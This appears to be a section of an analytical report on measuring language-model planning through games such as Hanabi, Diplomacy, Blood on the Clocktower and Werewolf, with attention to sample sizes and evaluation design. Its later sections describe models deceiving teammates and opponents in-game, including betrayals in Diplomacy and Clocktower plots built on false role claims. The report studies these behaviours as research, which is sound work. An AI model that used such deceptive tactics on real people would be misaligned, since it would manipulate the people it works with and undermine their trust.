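In the card game Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The team must play the cards of each of five colours in order, from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a clue. A clue identifies every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Each clue uses one of eight tokens, and a discard restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. The score is the sum of the highest card reached in each colour, to a maximum of 25.

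Hanabi requires planning because a clue given now leaves fewer clue tokens for later, and discarding the only red 5 makes a perfect score impossible. It also rewards conventions. For example, experienced players often treat a clue about a single card as a request to play it, although the clue gives only the card's colour or rank.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Separate copies of one model filled all the seats. Each model played ten games at each team size, with the same shuffles as the others. The researchers compared three settings:

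| Setting | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The current position, teammates' cards, and what clues have directly told each player | What the clues rule out |
| Sherlock | The same, plus a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities | How discards and visible cards change the odds |
| Mycroft | The current position, direct clues about its own cards, and its notes and reasoning from its previous turn | What the clues rule out and what its teammates know |

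In the Sherlock setting, the game software supplies deductions that the model has to make itself in the other settings. For example, if a red clue identifies only a player's second card, the first card can't be red.

| Players | Typical score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Specialised search programs, playing with copies of themselves | Above 23 |
| R3D2, a program trained to play Hanabi at any team size | At least 20 with two to four players, about 18 with five |
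| Experienced people | About 18 to 23 |
| Best language models | About 15 to 18 |
| Reasoning models in Watson | Generally above 13 |
| Models without extended reasoning | Below 10 |

The comparison favors the language models in one respect, because a team that ran out of lives kept its points, even though the game's published rules count running out of lives as a loss. This probably helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most, because it played aggressively until it had one life left and sometimes lost that one too.

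Ten games are too few to rank the leading models. In Sherlock, Grok-3-mini scored highest with three players (18.0) and four players (17.4), and was within half a point of the best score with two and five players. If scores have a standard deviation of three points from game to game, the difference between two ten-game averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

It is also unclear how much the supplied deductions helped. Moving from Watson to Sherlock raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by an average of 2.7 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1. Sherlock changes several things at once, so the deductions may not explain these differences. In a side experiment, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that included deductions, and 15.4 when they were removed.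 That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that missing deductions lowered the model's scores.

The models had clearer trouble keeping track of the game. They scored lower in Mycroft than in Sherlock, by 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Mycroft, o4-mini scored 11.3, about three points less than with the minimal Watson prompt, which at least reported what each teammate had been told. This looks more like a failure to maintain beliefs than a failure to plan.

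Even in Sherlock, the best models scored below most experienced people. Ramesh and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trouble inferring what teammates intend. That is plausible, but poor lookahead or a lack of shared conventions would also lower the score. An evaluator could give the whole team a written convention, then compare each move with the one chosen by a search program that assumes the teammates will follow that convention.

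### Playing with strangers

Specialised Hanabi programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves have scored about 24 points in two-player games, but they do much worse with unfamiliar partners. They may have learned signals that only their copies understand.

Language models may have less of this problem. When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini into teams of o4-mini, the mixed teams scored between o4-mini's 11.3 and Grok-3-mini's 14.9. Perhaps the models have learned the same human conventions from similar text. They may also use clues mostly for their literal content, which any partner can follow. That would help explain why they score lower than teams with well-developed conventions. The experiment covers only one pair of models.

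Training can also produce a good Hanabi score. Reinforcement learning on o3's games, with another model rating the moves, raised the small Qwen3-4B's score in Sherlock from about 4.8 points to 12.3, compared with about 8.1 for GPT-4.1. Some of the improvement carried over to a game in which ten players try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number without seeing each other's guesses. The trained model's teams won 73% of these games, up from 61%, and memorised Hanabi moves would not fully explain that gain.

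An earlier study, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested models on planning and social games and concluded that most cooperate and negotiate poorly. In Hanabi, o1 scored 16.4 with two players and 14.2 with five, but o1-mini scored only 6.8 with two. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 6, whereas Ramesh and colleagues later measured 14.2 for it with a simple prompt. They note that *SPIN-Bench* doesn't report how many games it used. Its prompt doesn't obviously explain the lower score, because Grok-3-mini did better with that prompt than with Watson.

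So the 2025 result understated the ability of at least one model. The top scores have barely changed since o1, but the strongest models in the newer study also date from 2025, so these scores are poor evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would play.

### Negotiation

*SPIN-Bench* also includes Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. Players negotiate in private, then write secret orders that all take effect at once, so any promise of support may be a lie. A good plan has to make use of other players' armies but still hold up if those players break their promises.

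Yao and colleagues scored the orders and the outcomes, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the messages on six qualities, including how often other players accepted a proposal, whether a deal served both sides, and whether the messages matched their sender's stated strategy. These ratings help describe how a model negotiates, but a model could write excellent proposals in support of a bad plan.

Duffy, who worked on another set of Diplomacy games, reports that models differed greatly in how often they betrayed allies. The software around the models also changed their behaviour, and its effect varied from model to model. A model's betrayal rate therefore isn't a fixed trait, and it doesn't measure planning either, because breaking a promise can be a good or a bad move.

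### Lying in Blood on the Clocktower

The journalist and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently spent about $20,000 having language models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game of secret roles. The evil players know who their teammates are, but each good player knows only their own role. Every day the group votes on whom to execute, and every night the chief evil player, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Many roles have special powers, and some of the information players get from them is false.

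*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ranks the models using 386 games in which copies of one model play as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Patel translates into winning 92% of games between the two.

The sample of 386 games is small for a full ranking. With ten models, for example, it would mean fewer than nine games per pair. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, reports error margins of about 100 points for models with 26 to 34 matches. If Patel's margins were similar, Astra would still be clearly ahead of Opus 4.6, but its true win rate could be from about 84% to 96%, and a 50-point gap between two models would be very weak evidence that one was better.

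Astra's lead may have come from judging evidence better rather than from lying better. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level when playing evil. OpenAI's advantage came from the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. That is better judgement about what is hidden, which doesn't necessarily involve better planning.

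Some of the evil teams' plots do look like planning. In one game, Astra's Demon posed as the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who is evil. A teammate whose power would still work after his death suggested that the Demon accuse him. He pointed out in a private message that an Undertaker, who learns the roles of executed players, might then back up the Demon's story. The village executed the teammate, and the Undertaker confirmed that he was evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

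In another game, the village had correctly identified the Demon. Claude Opus 5.5 was playing an evil teammate who would secretly become the new Demon if the first one died, so it joined the call to execute him. It also proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the village should next execute the player claiming to be the Saint. Executing the real Saint makes the good team lose immediately. Opus 4.6, which was playing the Saint, agreed to the deal. The game would continue because the teammate would become the Demon, but the deal set the other players up to misread this as evidence against the Saint.

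These plots are the best argument for using such games. Both evil players chose an action because of what others would learn from it a day later, which closely fits this report's definition of planning. A betting game rarely gives a player so many ways to shape what others believe. Agents that work with people or other agents will also have to interpret their partners and notice when someone is misleading them, and a poker score measures neither skill.

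But Patel picked these games because they were impressive. A reader can't tell how reliably the models plan without knowing how often similar plots failed, and Patel says that the games also expose limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. Blanco reports that 538 games are public, along with the models' reasoning, so someone could count the failures. Each team also consisted entirely of copies of the same model. Copies of Astra may find it easy to guess each other's plans, and the results don't show how Astra would do with unfamiliar teammates.

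The Demon's trick also depends on what opponents expect. Suppose the village thinks an Investigator claim is equally likely to be true or false. A real Investigator always accuses an evil player, and a false one accuses a teammate with probability *s* and a good player otherwise. Once the accused turns out to be evil,

$$P(\text{real Investigator})=\frac{1}{1+s}$$

If evil players never sacrifice a teammate, the confirmation proves that the player is good. If they sacrifice one a quarter of the time, the probability that the player is good is 80%. If they always do, it stays at 50%, so the village has learned nothing. As with bluffing in Kuhn poker, the move works only if it is rare enough. Whether the village was foolish to trust the Demon depends on how often Demons do this, and nobody can compute the equilibrium frequency for a game played in unrestricted English.

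### Votes and beliefs in Werewolf

Supplying a model with a belief can give researchers a standard for judging its actions. Kingston and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gao and others of Werewolf, a game in which a few secret werewolves kill villagers at night and everyone votes to remove a suspect by day. Software outside the model ranked the possible targets using rules the researchers had written, and showed the model this ranking. The model chose the top-ranked target only about 21% of the time.

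Gao and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on how much the model uses the belief, because exact agreement with the first choice is a strict test. Suppose the belief gives Anna a 40% chance of being a werewolf and Ben 35%, and most of the village is already voting for Ben. A lone vote against Anna would not remove her, so a model that uses the belief well may vote for Ben, which the test would count as a mismatch.

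The figure is also hard to interpret without a chance level. A model choosing at random would match the top target 20% of the time if there were five possible targets, and 10% of the time if there were ten. The figure isn't comparable with the consistency scores from small card games, where several actions can count as best responses to the same belief.

### Separating the planning from the rest

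The simplest improvement is to keep the partners fixed and swap one model at a time into the group. Any consistent change in results then comes from the new model, but the cause may be that the model happens to share the group's conventions, so the test needs several different groups. If the partners follow known programs, an evaluator can also calculate the best response to them.

One side may also be easier to play than the other, so in Clocktower Radio's matches two models play a game and then replay it with the teams swapped. Since April, both games in a match have used the same random seed, according to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026). Separate results for each side are more useful than the combined rating. For example, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same rating, but MiMo won 88% of its games as good and 58% as evil, while Kimi won 76% as good and 74% as evil.

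Splitting the results by role also leaves fewer games for each rating. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives seven models separate Werewolf ratings as wolf and as villager, based on ten matches between each pair of models. Two equally good players would split ten matches 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

Evaluators can also score what players believe about each other's roles. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game (2025)*, a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, measures how accurately models identify roles separately from how well they keep up a deception. Compared with rule-based players and records of human games, the models were better at conversation than at strategy. A model's stated guess may not reflect all the information it holds. In The Chameleon, models' answers about who was bluffing were less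 accurate than a probe's predictions from the models' hidden states.

Scripted speech would remove persuasion, which none of these designs does. Players could choose from a short list of claims, such as "I am the Investigator and Alex is evil", and programmed villagers could respond to each in a known way. The evaluator could then calculate the value of each lie.

This would allow a test like Stop/Go, based on the Demon's trick. In one version of the game, an Undertaker reveals the executed player's role, and in the other nobody does. The villagers trust an accuser more once they learn that the accused was evil. The evaluator would set the payoffs so that sacrificing a teammate is worthwhile only if the Demon gains that trust. A Demon that plans should accuse its teammate in the first version and a good player in the second, while one that has merely learned that sacrifices look clever would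 accuse its teammate in both.
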